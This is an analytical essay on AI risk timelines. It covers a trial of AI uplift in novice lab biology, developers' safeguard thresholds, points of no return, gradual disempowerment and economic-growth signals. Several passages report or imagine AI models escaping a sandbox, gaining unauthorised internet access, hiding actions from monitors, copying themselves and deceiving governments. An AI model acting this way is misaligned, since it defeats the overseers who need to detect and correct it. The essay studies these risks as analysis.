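The trial does not rule out an effect from AI. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the other group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Because the actual rates were so low, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site, which ran the trial, points out in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Two more successes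 in the AI group would have raised its rate to 7.8 per cent.

Other measures were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, a difference that was close to statistically significant. The share of people who reached each intermediate step was also higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the possibility of no benefit. The researchers also designed this analysis after seeing the low completion rates.

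The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they worked on separate tasks instead of a whole project. Some of the tasks were simpler than those an attacker would face.

### Whether hands-on skill still protects people

Sceptics think that novices will keep failing because they lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that is hard to write down and usually learned by practice. Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that building a biological weapon requires a series of difficult steps, most of them physical, all of which must succeed. With seven steps and a 50 per cent chance at each, the chance of completing them all is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8 per cent. Help with one or two steps would still leave the chance low.

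Modest help with every step would raise the overall chance of success much more. If AI made each step 1.4 times as likely to succeed, as in the pooled estimate, the chance per step would rise from 50 to about 71 per cent. The chance of completing all seven would be 0.71⁷, or 9 per cent, nearly twelve times as high. But gains did not multiply like this in the trial. Three separate gains of 1.4 would make the core sequence almost 2.9 times as likely to succeed, while Hong and colleagues estimated that it was only 1.3 times as likely, with a range that again included no benefit.

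Jia and colleagues, of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, think critics exaggerate the barrier by combining two kinds of skill. People can learn basic techniques, such as pipetting and sterile work, in days with a teacher or weeks without one, but learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes can take years. Jia and colleagues say the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. If so, many biology graduates could already follow it, and the lack of attacks would be because they lack the motive or materials, not the skill. AI would then add fewer capable people than the table suggests, though those it added might be more dangerous.

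The best evidence against the sceptics comes from the trial itself. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined participants' notebooks and conversations with AI, focusing on a planning step in the DNA task that needed no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 members of the AI group as having passed this step because their requests included the right materials. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate at the manual stage could have been as high as 41 per cent, rather than the 21 per cent that the original count implies.

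Many of the other participants got bad advice from the models. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models often gave quick, plausible answers that were wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly written questions better, so a new trial might show a larger benefit. The 41 per cent figure may still be too high, because people who spotted the right plan despite bad advice may also have been better at laboratory work.

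Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, but it is a fair measure of how much mid-2025 models helped beginners who had four hours of training in how to use AI. The result suggests that AI has made each novice at most somewhat more capable, far short of the thousandfold increase in capable actors on which the 9.5 per cent figure is based. Nobody has published a comparable trial of 2026 models, so this evidence may be out of date.

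### What developers' thresholds mean

AI companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and commit to stronger safeguards when a model may have reached one. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. Anthropic did so in May with Claude Opus 4, though it said it had not established that the model had reached the threshold. It ruled out that the model had reached the next threshold, which concerns help for state weapons programmes. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July, without definite evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

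These decisions were precautions and do not show that the models could help someone complete a weapon. Participants in the laboratory trial had access to Claude Opus 4 without its safety classifiers, but completed the core tasks no more often than the group without AI. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, likewise says that developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices. It also says it is hard to tell how much material obstacles still hold attackers back.

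A company's safeguards protect only the models it controls, and a developer can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the researcher Steph Guerra says her team tested several open models and found that they were about as capable as the leading closed models and that their safeguards were easy and cheap to remove. A threshold may therefore delay the spread of a capability only until an open model has it too.

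Guerra stresses that information from a model is one small step towards an attack. Someone would still have to obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. RAND recommends obstacles throughout this process, including checks on orders for synthetic DNA, early detection of misuse, and a quick response that identifies the attacker. In the formula, safeguards on AI models reduce the number of capable actors, while checks on DNA orders could stop many of them at once, including those who use a modified open model.

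Governments have begun to build some of these defences. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, and biosecurity experts have given them tempered praise, according to a report in Science listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* (November 2026). The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* (2026). If someone published a dangerous method online, only DNA suppliers that were already checking orders could block the first ones.

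## Judging whether dependence and politics could close the window without a takeover

One example in Kokotajlo's October 2020 post is a point of no return that comes about through ordinary economics and politics. Companies use many weak, narrow AI systems throughout the economy, and a slow takeoff is beginning. The systems become more capable much faster than researchers learn to align them. Some people want to slow this down, or at least keep AI out of positions of power, but AI makes so much money that their opponents are too strong.

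Both parts of the example have to be true for it to be too late. If alignment research kept up with capabilities, nobody would need to slow AI down, and if slowing it down were politically possible, researchers might have time to catch up. Suppose that dangerous systems are four years away and alignment research needs seven years. Researchers then need a three-year delay. If the companies and voters who profit from AI will accept at most a one-year delay, it is already too late, even though the dangerous systems don't exist yet and governments are legally free to ban them.

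Kokotajlo imagines people looking back and wishing they had done more safety research earlier, or built a political movement when there was less opposition. Late research could still be useful if something delayed the dangerous systems, but a movement would get harder to build every year because more people would be earning their living from AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, imagines the employees of AI companies, service firms and infrastructure providers joining AI entrepreneurs in an "AI-loyalist" bloc, with the money and political power to keep the industry growing. Its members could do this without deceiving anyone, by defending their jobs as mining towns have defended coal.

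### Losing the will to switch AI off

Gabriel Alfour, who advocates a pause in AI development, calls this kind of loss the soft point of no return in his October 2025 essay *AI Timelines and Points of No Return*. At the soft point, the geopolitical will to switch AI systems off has gone, whereas at the hard point the systems can prevent people from switching them off. When Alfour introduced the essay on LessWrong, he described the soft point a little differently, as the moment when there are AI systems that people will not want to turn off, perhaps because they are too intertwined with the economy, military systems, geopolitics or romantic relationships.

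The two descriptions can give different dates for the soft point. Suppose most citizens of two rival countries want to shut down their AI systems, but each government keeps its own running for fear of the other. The world has then passed the soft point as the essay defines it, because geopolitical will is missing. It may not have passed the point as described on LessWrong, because most people want to turn the systems off. The essay's definition is more useful for judging whether it is too late, since what people want makes no difference if nobody can act on it.

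Alfour believes that the soft point is quite likely to come first. This is plausible, because it requires much less of the AI. A system might reach the soft point just by running a country's payments so well that nobody would accept a month without it, whereas to reach the hard point it would have to withstand every government that tried to cut off its power or seize its computers. But the hard point could come first if an AI system secretly copied itself to computers around the world while most people were still willing to switch it off.

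One reader of the essay replied that the soft point had clearly already passed. Few people want to switch off today's AI systems, but most people have seen no convincing evidence that these systems will take control of the world, and they might act differently if they had. Influence depends on what people could achieve if they tried, so a better test is whether they would switch a system off after seeing good evidence that it was dangerous.

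Alfour also claims that the soft point is roughly as irrecoverable as the hard one. This is harder to accept because people often change their minds, so the claim needs an explanation of how a society could lose the will to control AI and be unable to regain it.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures currently serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them explicitly, for instance by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Institutions also depend on human work and thought, which gives them a reason to look after people even when nobody is steering. For example, a government that cares only about revenue still gains from educating its citizens, because they then earn more and pay more tax.

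The economy depends on people in the same way. For over a century, about 60 per cent of output in the United States has gone to pay workers, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of output. Companies need people to make their products and to buy them. If AI did most of the work, most income would by default no longer go to workers. Workers would then have less to spend, so companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

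Kulveit and colleagues describe three ways in which states depend on people, all of which AI could weaken:

| What the state needs | How this protects people | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue | The state gains when people are productive | Revenue comes from AI profits, so neglecting citizens costs less |
| Soldiers, police and intelligence staff | They can refuse orders or let a government fall | AI systems follow the orders, and surveillance stops protests early |
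| People to write and apply the law | They use their own judgement | Laws become too complex for people to follow without AI |

They compare this with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. Citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the army and social elites loyal. In South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, autocratic governments needed educated citizens, and their investment in education helped turn both countries into democracies after two generations.

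The comparison is useful, but it doesn't show how far the effect would go. Norway has a large oil income and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. Established democracies might therefore resist the effect of AI revenue for a long time. But every state so far, including the least democratic oil state, has needed human soldiers and officials, so there is no precedent for how a government would behave if it didn't need them.

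The process can happen without any AI system seeking power or disobeying. A company that has people check every decision will lose business to one that lets AI decide faster, and governments face the same pressure from foreign rivals. Each company or government can have good reasons to hand a little more work to AI. Aligning individual AI systems with their owners' wishes would not stop this, because the owners want to hand the work over.

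People might not notice the loss while it was happening. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose their share of economic and political influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment would be enough for a point of no return, since people can be comfortable and still be unable to change AI policy. In one simplified model in the paper, wages grow at first and then collapse before AI has automated everything. If voters judged AI by their pay, they would turn against it only after employers had stopped needing most of them.

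Kulveit and colleagues also quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 saw a 50 per cent chance that people would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to human extinction. If this happened, he thought people would most likely lose control between 2030 and 2040, and the last of them would die between 2040 and 2050. This is one person's judgement, but on his timeline people might live on for years after losing control.

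### Why the steps are hard to reverse

Dependence on AI can grow before AI can do a job. If people expect AI to take over a profession, they have less reason to train for it, and employers have less reason to teach them. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. It leaves fewer skilled people to do the work, so employers need AI more.

If a tax office gave AI the work of 10,000 caseworkers, a month later it could probably rehire most of them. After six years, many would have retired or changed careers, the training courses would have closed, and preparing new staff would take two years. Officials could switch the AI off just as easily at either point, but doing so after a month would mean a few difficult weeks, while doing so after six years would mean two years in which the government couldn't collect much of its revenue. A minister would need to be only slightly worried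 to switch it off after a month, but would have to be desperate to do it after six years.

A country that acts alone also risks losing ground to its competitors. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to keep people in charge, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence. The measures they propose, such as requiring human oversight of critical decisions or restricting what AI systems can own, mostly sacrifice some of AI's value. The more value a measure sacrifices, the more companies gain by evading it, so they expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps.

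Solving the problem in one part of society can also make it worse in another. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, which would protect people who had lost their jobs. But those people would then depend on the government for their living, while the government no longer depended on them for taxes, which would give the state economic leverage over its citizens. Similarly, giving officials the power to keep harmful AI-made content out of public life would give them more control over what citizens know about those officials.

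These arguments explain why reversal would be difficult, but they don't show that it would be impossible. Kulveit and colleagues believe that intervention is still possible, although they also write that no one has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. If influence means what people can feasibly do, then without a plan they have less influence over this danger now than they seem to. That could change if research produced a plan, so a group's influence would not necessarily decline steadily from now on.

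### Whether people would fight back

Jedlička objects that people in such scenarios hardly resist. He criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He says both include feedback that worsens the danger but none that would hold it back. He considers them close to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. Real societies argue about what a technology is doing to them, and people who lose out organise.

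His historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He acknowledges that the direct effects were often short-lived, so the examples are better evidence that people resist than that they succeed. Today's opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike, tried to sabotage AI training with corrupted data, and won attention through the film and television writers' union, which demanded rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička thinks these protests are too small to halt the spread of AI but could grow, partly because many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals who may be good at organising.

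Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance, but they argue that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it had any effect. Jedlička notes this assumption and still finds a smooth transition unlikely. Whether he is right depends largely on when people resist. A strike works because the employer loses output. If AI can do 80 per cent of the strikers' work, the employer loses only a fifth of what it would have lost before, even if just as many people walk out. Resistance would therefore have a much better chance if it began while employers and armies still needed people.

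Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it, because countries differ. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies deploy AI. Disempowerment could go much further in one country than in another, and some countries might reverse it.

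Competition might not eliminate these differences quickly. Suppose a cautious country's economy grows by 2 per cent a year and a rival that has handed everything to AI grows by 10 per cent. After ten years, the rival's economy will have slightly more than doubled relative to the cautious country's. That is a serious disadvantage, but countries govern themselves next to neighbours far more than twice their size. After thirty years, the relative increase will be almost tenfold, and the cautious country might find it much harder to stay independent. Its citizens could thus keep their influence at home for decades. But they would have less and less influence over AI in the rival country, and a dangerous system built there could still harm them.

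The criticism is strong against anyone who treats gradual disempowerment as the most likely future, but it is a weaker reason to dismiss the possibility, because some of Jedlička's own mechanisms could make disempowerment worse. His AI-loyalist bloc would oppose any slowdown. He also describes technological lock-in, in which sunk costs and established routines make an early choice hard to reverse even if it wasn't technically the best. Conflict could reduce or increase the risk, since a mass movement might force governments to restrain AI or frighten them into using it to watch the movement's members.

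### Whether lost political will can return

The most direct objection to the soft point came from a reader of Alfour's essay, who pointed out that geopolitical will fluctuates. It may be absent now, appear in a few years and disappear again, so the reader asked in what sense its absence is a point of no return.

The reader gave several ways in which it might reappear. China's leader, Xi Jinping, might demand international negotiations to stop superintelligence and threaten nuclear war. In a democracy, voters who had lost their jobs to AI might elect politicians who opposed it, or frighten those in office into changing their positions. More exotically, military officers might stage a coup, promising, among other things, to stop AI. The reader admitted that none of these was pleasant or sure to work, since a small developer might still build superintelligence in secret. The reader also acknowledged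 that an election four years away could come too late.

Alfour replied that he had explained himself badly. He meant a time when everything is "so captive" that no independent will to govern remains, rather than a time when nobody happens to want regulation.

The formula for the chance that at least one of many actors uses a weapon also shows how these two situations differ, if years replace actors. Let *q* be the chance that, in any given year, enough governments will want to stop dangerous AI. If *q* is 20 per cent and the years are independent, governments will probably not act this year, but there is an 89 per cent chance that they will want to at some time in the next ten. This is the reader's fluctuating will, and it would be wrong to call it lost. If institutions become so captive that *q* falls to 1 per cent, the ten-year chance falls to about 10 per cent. In both cases, an observer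 would probably see governments do nothing this year.

Time matters as well as captivity. If AI systems will reach the hard point in three years, a *q* of 20 per cent gives only a 49 per cent chance that governments will want to act before then. A temporary loss of will, like the closure of the safety institute, can then have a permanent effect. The real chance is probably lower, because the years aren't independent: governments that refuse to act one year are likely to refuse the next. A brief burst of alarm may also end before anyone has negotiated a treaty.

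Governments also need the means to act when they want to. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses "off switch" for the ability to monitor and restrict AI development, which humanity would have to develop before using. If that takes three years and governments show no interest until a year before they need it, their earlier lack of interest will have closed the window, even though they later changed their minds.

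Alfour's reply keeps the idea of a soft point plausible but makes such a point hard to recognise, because almost any failure to regulate AI could look like captivity to someone who expected it. A better sign would be that governments no longer adopt or enforce rules that AI companies dislike, even after a serious accident. Kulveit and colleagues suggest other things to measure, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the role of AI in security forces and lawmaking. If all of these increased while regulation weakened, captivity would be a more convincing explanation for the weakening than indifference.

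An autocrat who used AI to replace unreliable officials and suppress protest, or a government with emergency powers, might still be able to shut down data centres after citizens had lost all influence. So the reader's example of Xi could still work in a society whose people had passed the soft point. It would fail if the autocrat relied on AI systems for advice and protection and could not safely turn against them.

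Alfour thinks some of the loss has already happened. In his view, a single country in the G20 group of major economies could once have made banning superintelligence a priority, and any Western country could have decided to fight the big technology companies and lead others. He considers such leadership inconceivable now. The reader disagreed on both counts. Alfour evidently does not think all is lost, since he has also posted a proposal for how middle powers might prevent superintelligence.

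Believing that nobody can slow AI down could also help make it true. Jedlička cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, if every government assumes that the others will never agree to restrain AI, none will try to propose it. A forecaster who announces too early that the soft point has passed may discourage people who could still have done something. But a false belief is easier to correct than real dependence, because one government can show the others they were wrong by making a serious offer.

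### What OpenAI's reversals and pauses show

In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, then brought GPT-4o back for paying customers after users protested. Many of them had become attached to the model. This was a small example of the soft point as Alfour described it on LessWrong, because only users' demand kept the company from leaving the model off. Earlier that year, Kulveit and colleagues had noted that a growing number of people described advanced AI models as close friends.

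The GPT-4o case is weak evidence about a dangerous system. OpenAI was replacing one product with another, so it had little reason to resist its customers. It might have been firmer if it had believed that GPT-4o could cause a catastrophe. But a hospital or bank that had built its work around an AI system would have much stronger grounds for objecting than users who can manage without a favourite chatbot.

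The events of 2026 are better evidence that a company can stop. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it. The company also moved resources to safety. In September, OpenAI paused this training again after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company resumed on 1 October, after tightening security and barring internet access.

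The pauses count against a simple version of Kokotajlo's example, in which the money at stake makes any slowdown impossible. OpenAI stopped its most advanced work twice within two months, even though it had a great deal to lose by doing so. The pauses came after visible failures, which suggests that the people in charge can still respond to evidence.

But they fall far short of the slowdown that people in the example wanted. The September pause lasted less than a month, and OpenAI used it to make further training safer, which a company can see is in its own interest. Delaying more capable systems for three years, as in the opening example, would mean giving up income and perhaps its lead. OpenAI also made these decisions itself, so they did not bind its competitors or show that a government could have imposed them. A stronger test would be a long pause that several companies accepted against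 their commercial interests, or one that a government enforced.

Before resuming, OpenAI tested its new defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported other weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times. Both of OpenAI's pauses began because somebody noticed what a model had done, so if agents can hide their actions, a company that is still willing to stop may not learn that it needs to.

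## Judging whether the window closes before or after the economy is transformed

Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, posted on 29 December 2020, against relying on an economic boom to give warning before the window closes, although forecasters often use economic growth to judge how near advanced AI is. He thought the AI point of no return could well come years before gross world product (GWP) began to grow noticeably faster, meaning something like 9 per cent a year or more. He accepted that it could also come at the same time as faster growth, or years after it.

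Kokotajlo was objecting to the common habit of using economic growth to define and forecast AI progress. Ajeya Cotra had defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. People had also told Kokotajlo that transformative AI must be more than five years away, because otherwise AI would already be raising growth a little. Even if they were right about growth, they could be wrong about how much time was left to reduce the risk.

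### Two effects of AI, each with its own lag

Kokotajlo doubted that fusion power, space mining or anything else besides AI would speed up world growth in the next twenty years. Faster growth would therefore result from AI capabilities. He compared predicting AI from growth trends to predicting fossil fuel use from a graph of world temperatures. The point of no return would also result from AI capabilities, but possibly from different ones and after a different delay.

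Let C be the year in which the necessary capabilities arrive and L the lag before they take effect. The window closes before growth accelerates if

C(window) + L(window) < C(growth) + L(growth)

Suppose AI that can raise growth arrives in year 3 and takes six years to spread, so growth accelerates in year 9. AI that can close the window arrives in year 5 and takes one year to close it. The window then closes in year 6, three years before growth accelerates, even though the AI that closes it arrived two years after the AI that raises growth. If closing the window also took six years, it would close in year 11, two years after growth accelerates.

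Kokotajlo expected a shorter lag before the window closes than before world growth rises, because an unaligned AI only has to neutralise the people who might stop it. Wars can also be quick, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. To raise world growth, companies have to design and test new products, build factories, and compete with established firms that have already paid for theirs.

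This is less convincing for some triggers than for others. A flawed safety method could close the window within months. But people become dependent on AI only as it spreads through the economy, and that spread also raises growth, so if dependence closes the window, the boom could easily come first.

Kokotajlo also argued that uncertainty supported his view, since anyone who expects the window to close just as growth accelerates has to show that both the capabilities and the lags are similar. This is a good argument against expecting the two events to coincide, but it doesn't show which comes first. Suppose a forecaster's best guess is that they will happen in the same year, and the gap between them is normally distributed with a standard deviation of four years. There is then only about a 20 per cent chance that they will happen within a year of each other, but the window is as likely to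 close after growth accelerates as before.

### Reasons for growth to come late

AI might be dangerous while it is still too expensive to change the economy. Kokotajlo imagines a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. Running one copy all year would cost about $88 million, which a government or a rich political faction might pay for a brilliant strategist. But employers would not use it to replace workers who cost $50 an hour, 200 times less. The AI would take nearly eight years to become as cheap as those workers if its cost halved every year, or a little over two if its cost fell tenfold every year.

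Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gives a reason to doubt this scenario in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023). He used a standard estimate of the brain's computing power to calculate that renting the same amount would cost about $10 an hour. He therefore expected AI to do a task more cheaply than people as soon as it could do the task, though he acknowledged that the first systems might be very expensive to run. An expensive phase of only a few months would do little to delay growth.

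Countries might also hoard their AI. In a cold war between superpowers, most of the best AI research might not be for sale, so economic growth would stay normal while capabilities increased. Christiano found this hard to imagine, because a country that hoarded its AI would need a very large lead to stay ahead of a rival that used AI to grow faster. Another forum member replied that a large lead might be unnecessary if money could not buy progress. The best researchers might refuse to change sides, and chip makers might refuse to sell. Releasing a product might also show competitors how it worked.

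Even cheap, commercially available AI may spread slowly. Matthew Barnett, commenting on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, quoted an economics textbook that says major new technologies, such as the steam engine and the electric dynamo, can reduce output and productivity at first because businesses have to reorganise around them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, suggested that regulation might also keep AI from transforming the economy until AI was powerful enough to get round the rules. In his main scenario there is no boom, and growth stays at about 5 per cent a year until AI suddenly kills everyone.

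Christiano expected AI to spread faster than earlier technologies. He told Kokotajlo that AI products would take much less time to develop, so companies could deploy them and raise growth in the months or years before substantially better versions appeared. Kokotajlo found Christiano's examples helpful but did not significantly change his own view.

Kokotajlo suggested that AI could speed up its own development so much that a series of better systems would exist before the first useful one had affected economic growth. Suppose the first system takes four years to spread through the economy and accelerate growth. The second arrives after two years, the third a year later, the fourth six months after that, and the fifth three months after the fourth. The fifth system then arrives 3.75 years after the first, three months before growth accelerates. If it can close the window for reducing AI risk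 within those three months, the boom comes too late to be a warning.

One reader doubted that research would speed up in this way while people were still involved, because people need time to have ideas and train new experts. The reader expected research to keep taking months until AI no longer needed people, after which progress could be extremely fast. That would leave even less time for economic growth to serve as a warning.

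### Whether AI will be useful before it is dangerous

AI can be economically useful in many more ways than it can close the window, so some of the economic benefits should come first. Kokotajlo replies to this objection in the copy of his post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, arguing that a few useful products are not enough to speed up world growth. AI would have to automate an unusually large share of the tasks that people do, say 30 per cent, and by then it might also have learned enough to cause at least one point of no return.

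How likely the window is to close before the economy is transformed depends on how many skills a dangerous AI needs. Suppose AI learns tasks in random order. If closing the window takes two skills, the chance that AI has both by the time it can do 30 per cent of tasks is 0.3², or 9 per cent. With ten separate routes, each needing a different pair of skills, the chance that at least one is open is 61 per cent. If each route needs three skills, that chance falls to 24 per cent.

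AI doesn't learn tasks in random order, though. It has become good at writing and programming before it can do most physical work, and a system that has to reassure officials or hack into computers needs those skills more than physical ones. This makes Kokotajlo's reply more plausible, but a route to the point of no return that needs robots or new factories is less likely to come early.

In a 2021 question session, Kokotajlo asked Christiano to estimate the likelihood of several scenarios in which the window might close before growth accelerated. Christiano called his answers unreliable and "made up on the spot".

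| Scenario | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| World output starts to double within one year before it has finished doubling within four | 25% |
| AI lets a small group take over the world before it raises growth | 10% |
| Many small groups become able to make weapons of mass destruction before growth accelerates | 5% |
| AI developers hoard their technology so that it does not raise growth | 5% |
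| At some time before growth accelerates, AI makes important people's beliefs less accurate overall | 50% |

The last estimate is high because it counts even a small and temporary decline, which would not close the window. If the other four scenarios were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 39 per cent. Christiano didn't think all of them would necessarily close the window first. Even if only half of such cases did, a planner waiting for a boom would face about a 20 per cent chance of waiting too long.

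Christiano also thought that whether the point of no return comes before or after the economy is transformed depends on what people could do to prevent the outcome. If nobody makes an unusual effort, the outcome may be inevitable well before advanced AI exists. If people could create unprecedented political will, he thought the economy would most likely be growing by more than 100 per cent a year before it became too late. He knew of no reasonable definition on which the point of no return was very likely to come before significant economic acceleration. His disagreement with Kokotajlo is therefore partly about which people could act and what they could do.

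### A slow takeoff without a boom

Kokotajlo proposed defining a slow takeoff by five features of the period before AI causes the first major point of no return. The more of these features the period has, the slower the takeoff. The table lists the features alongside events of 2025 and 2026 from earlier sections.

| Feature | What Kokotajlo meant | Recent signs |
|---|---|---|
| Warning shots | Smaller failures of alignment from which people can learn | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face |
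| Heterogeneity | The important AI systems are diverse, not adjusted copies of one model | Unclear: several companies train their own models, but copies of one system can share its faults |
| Risk awareness | Many more people are much more worried about AI | Over a million people read *AI 2027*, and OpenAI paused training twice |
| Many projects | Progress is spread widely instead of being limited to a few projects | Open models came close to the leading closed ones in RAND's tests |
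| A strange world | Important things happen fast and new technology changes the strategic situation | AI changed strangers' minds better than world-champion debaters did |

By these standards the takeoff looks fairly slow so far, even though world economic growth has not surged. This supports Kokotajlo's claim that the features he describes can appear without a boom. But we can't yet tell whether 2026 falls in the period he had in mind, because that period leads up to an event nobody can date. His definition describes what people need from a slow takeoff, such as failures they can learn from, but it can't help forecasters predict when the window will close.

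Kokotajlo admitted that his definition was imprecise, and readers suggested additions. One proposed foreseeability, meaning that nobody builds a system with a transformative ability while most influential people think such a system is very unlikely within a year. Kokotajlo liked the idea and considered combining it with warning shots and risk awareness into a single measure of how surprised people are.

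Kokotajlo used two scenarios to show how his definition and one based on growth could lead to different conclusions. In the first, companies take years to deploy new technology, while a deceptive AI needs much less time to neutralise its opponents. Weaker systems have already made huge profits and caused visible failures, so everyone is alarmed and many different projects are under way. The takeoff is slow by Kokotajlo's definition, but the window still closes before growth accelerates. When the boom comes, annual growth goes from 3 per cent to 300 per cent without a period at 30 per cent in between, which is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition.

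In the other scenario, a government and a leading technology company use all the country's major computing centres to build the AI that costs $10,000 an hour. It soon neutralises its opponents, perhaps by persuading the government that certain restrictions are enough to make it safe. The AI then has to overcome those restrictions and obtain more computing power, and it is too expensive to change the economy quickly, so world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, although the people who might have stopped the AI had very little time.

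Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* also distinguishes growth in AI's capabilities from growth in its effects on the world. He uses GDP to measure the effects because it is correlated with military power and technological progress, but he warns that the economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities exist. In an extreme case, regulation would prevent almost any economic effect until a misaligned AI suddenly took power.

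Davidson's own forecast shows how this could happen. His model's central estimate was about three years between AI that could do 20 per cent of human cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could do all of them. If businesses took six years to adopt the earlier systems, AI that could do all the tasks would exist about three years before the earlier systems had their full effect on growth. Davidson acknowledges that his economic forecasts leave out various delays of this kind.

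### European conquest before the industrial revolution

Kokotajlo saw European colonialism as a precedent for a point of no return that comes before rapid economic growth. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. They dominated the oceans from ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia, and could coerce many kingdoms they did not rule. Yet the industrial revolution is usually said to have begun around 1760, and Kokotajlo dated the start of very rapid world growth to about 1850. He thought that by 1700 non-Western peoples could do little to stop the West from dominating the world, which would put their point of no return about 150 years before the boom.

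The example does support the idea that power and growth can come from different technologies. Europeans crossed oceans and won battles with sailing ships and guns, and steam engines and factories came later. The example also shows that a group can take control of other people's territory without first transforming the world economy.

The history of European conquest is weaker evidence that the outcome was settled by 1700. China was still a great power that no European state could have conquered. Britain did not begin to rule large parts of India until after 1757, and European states colonised most of Africa only in the late nineteenth century, when world growth was already much faster. Disease also killed much of the population of the Americas, which made conquest there far easier than a lead in technology alone would have. Kokotajlo himself warned against relying on the comparison, partly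 because it has no clear equivalent of an alignment failure.

Christiano objected in the comments that growth had already begun to speed up by 1700. He used population figures, which are a rough guide to output in societies where most people live near subsistence. These are the average annual growth rates:

| Period | United Kingdom | Spain | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
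| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.28% | 0.41% |

All these rates are tiny by modern standards, but Christiano thought even 0.14 per cent was fast for the time. If the world had grown at that rate from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have become about 4,000 times as large, but by common estimates it became only about fifty times as large. Britain's growth between 1500 and 1700 was therefore a sign that something unusual was happening.

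He translated this into modern terms by imagining that American output doubled in fifteen years and then again in seven, or growth of about 5 per cent a year and then about 10. An observer might not be sure the economy had changed until the end of the second doubling, but strange things would already be happening during it. Christiano said a scenario like this wouldn't surprise him, and that if Kokotajlo had the same thing in mind, they might not really disagree.

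Kokotajlo replied that he had chosen 1700 because faster growth first became visible then, and that by that time it was already too late. But he accepted that the history was weaker evidence than he had thought for a large gap between growth and the point of no return. He also agreed that growth in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world growth, because growth will probably accelerate there first. If a country that produces a quarter of world output went from 2 to 10 per cent growth and nothing else changed, world growth would rise by only 2 percentage points, so the country's own figures would be a much clearer warning.

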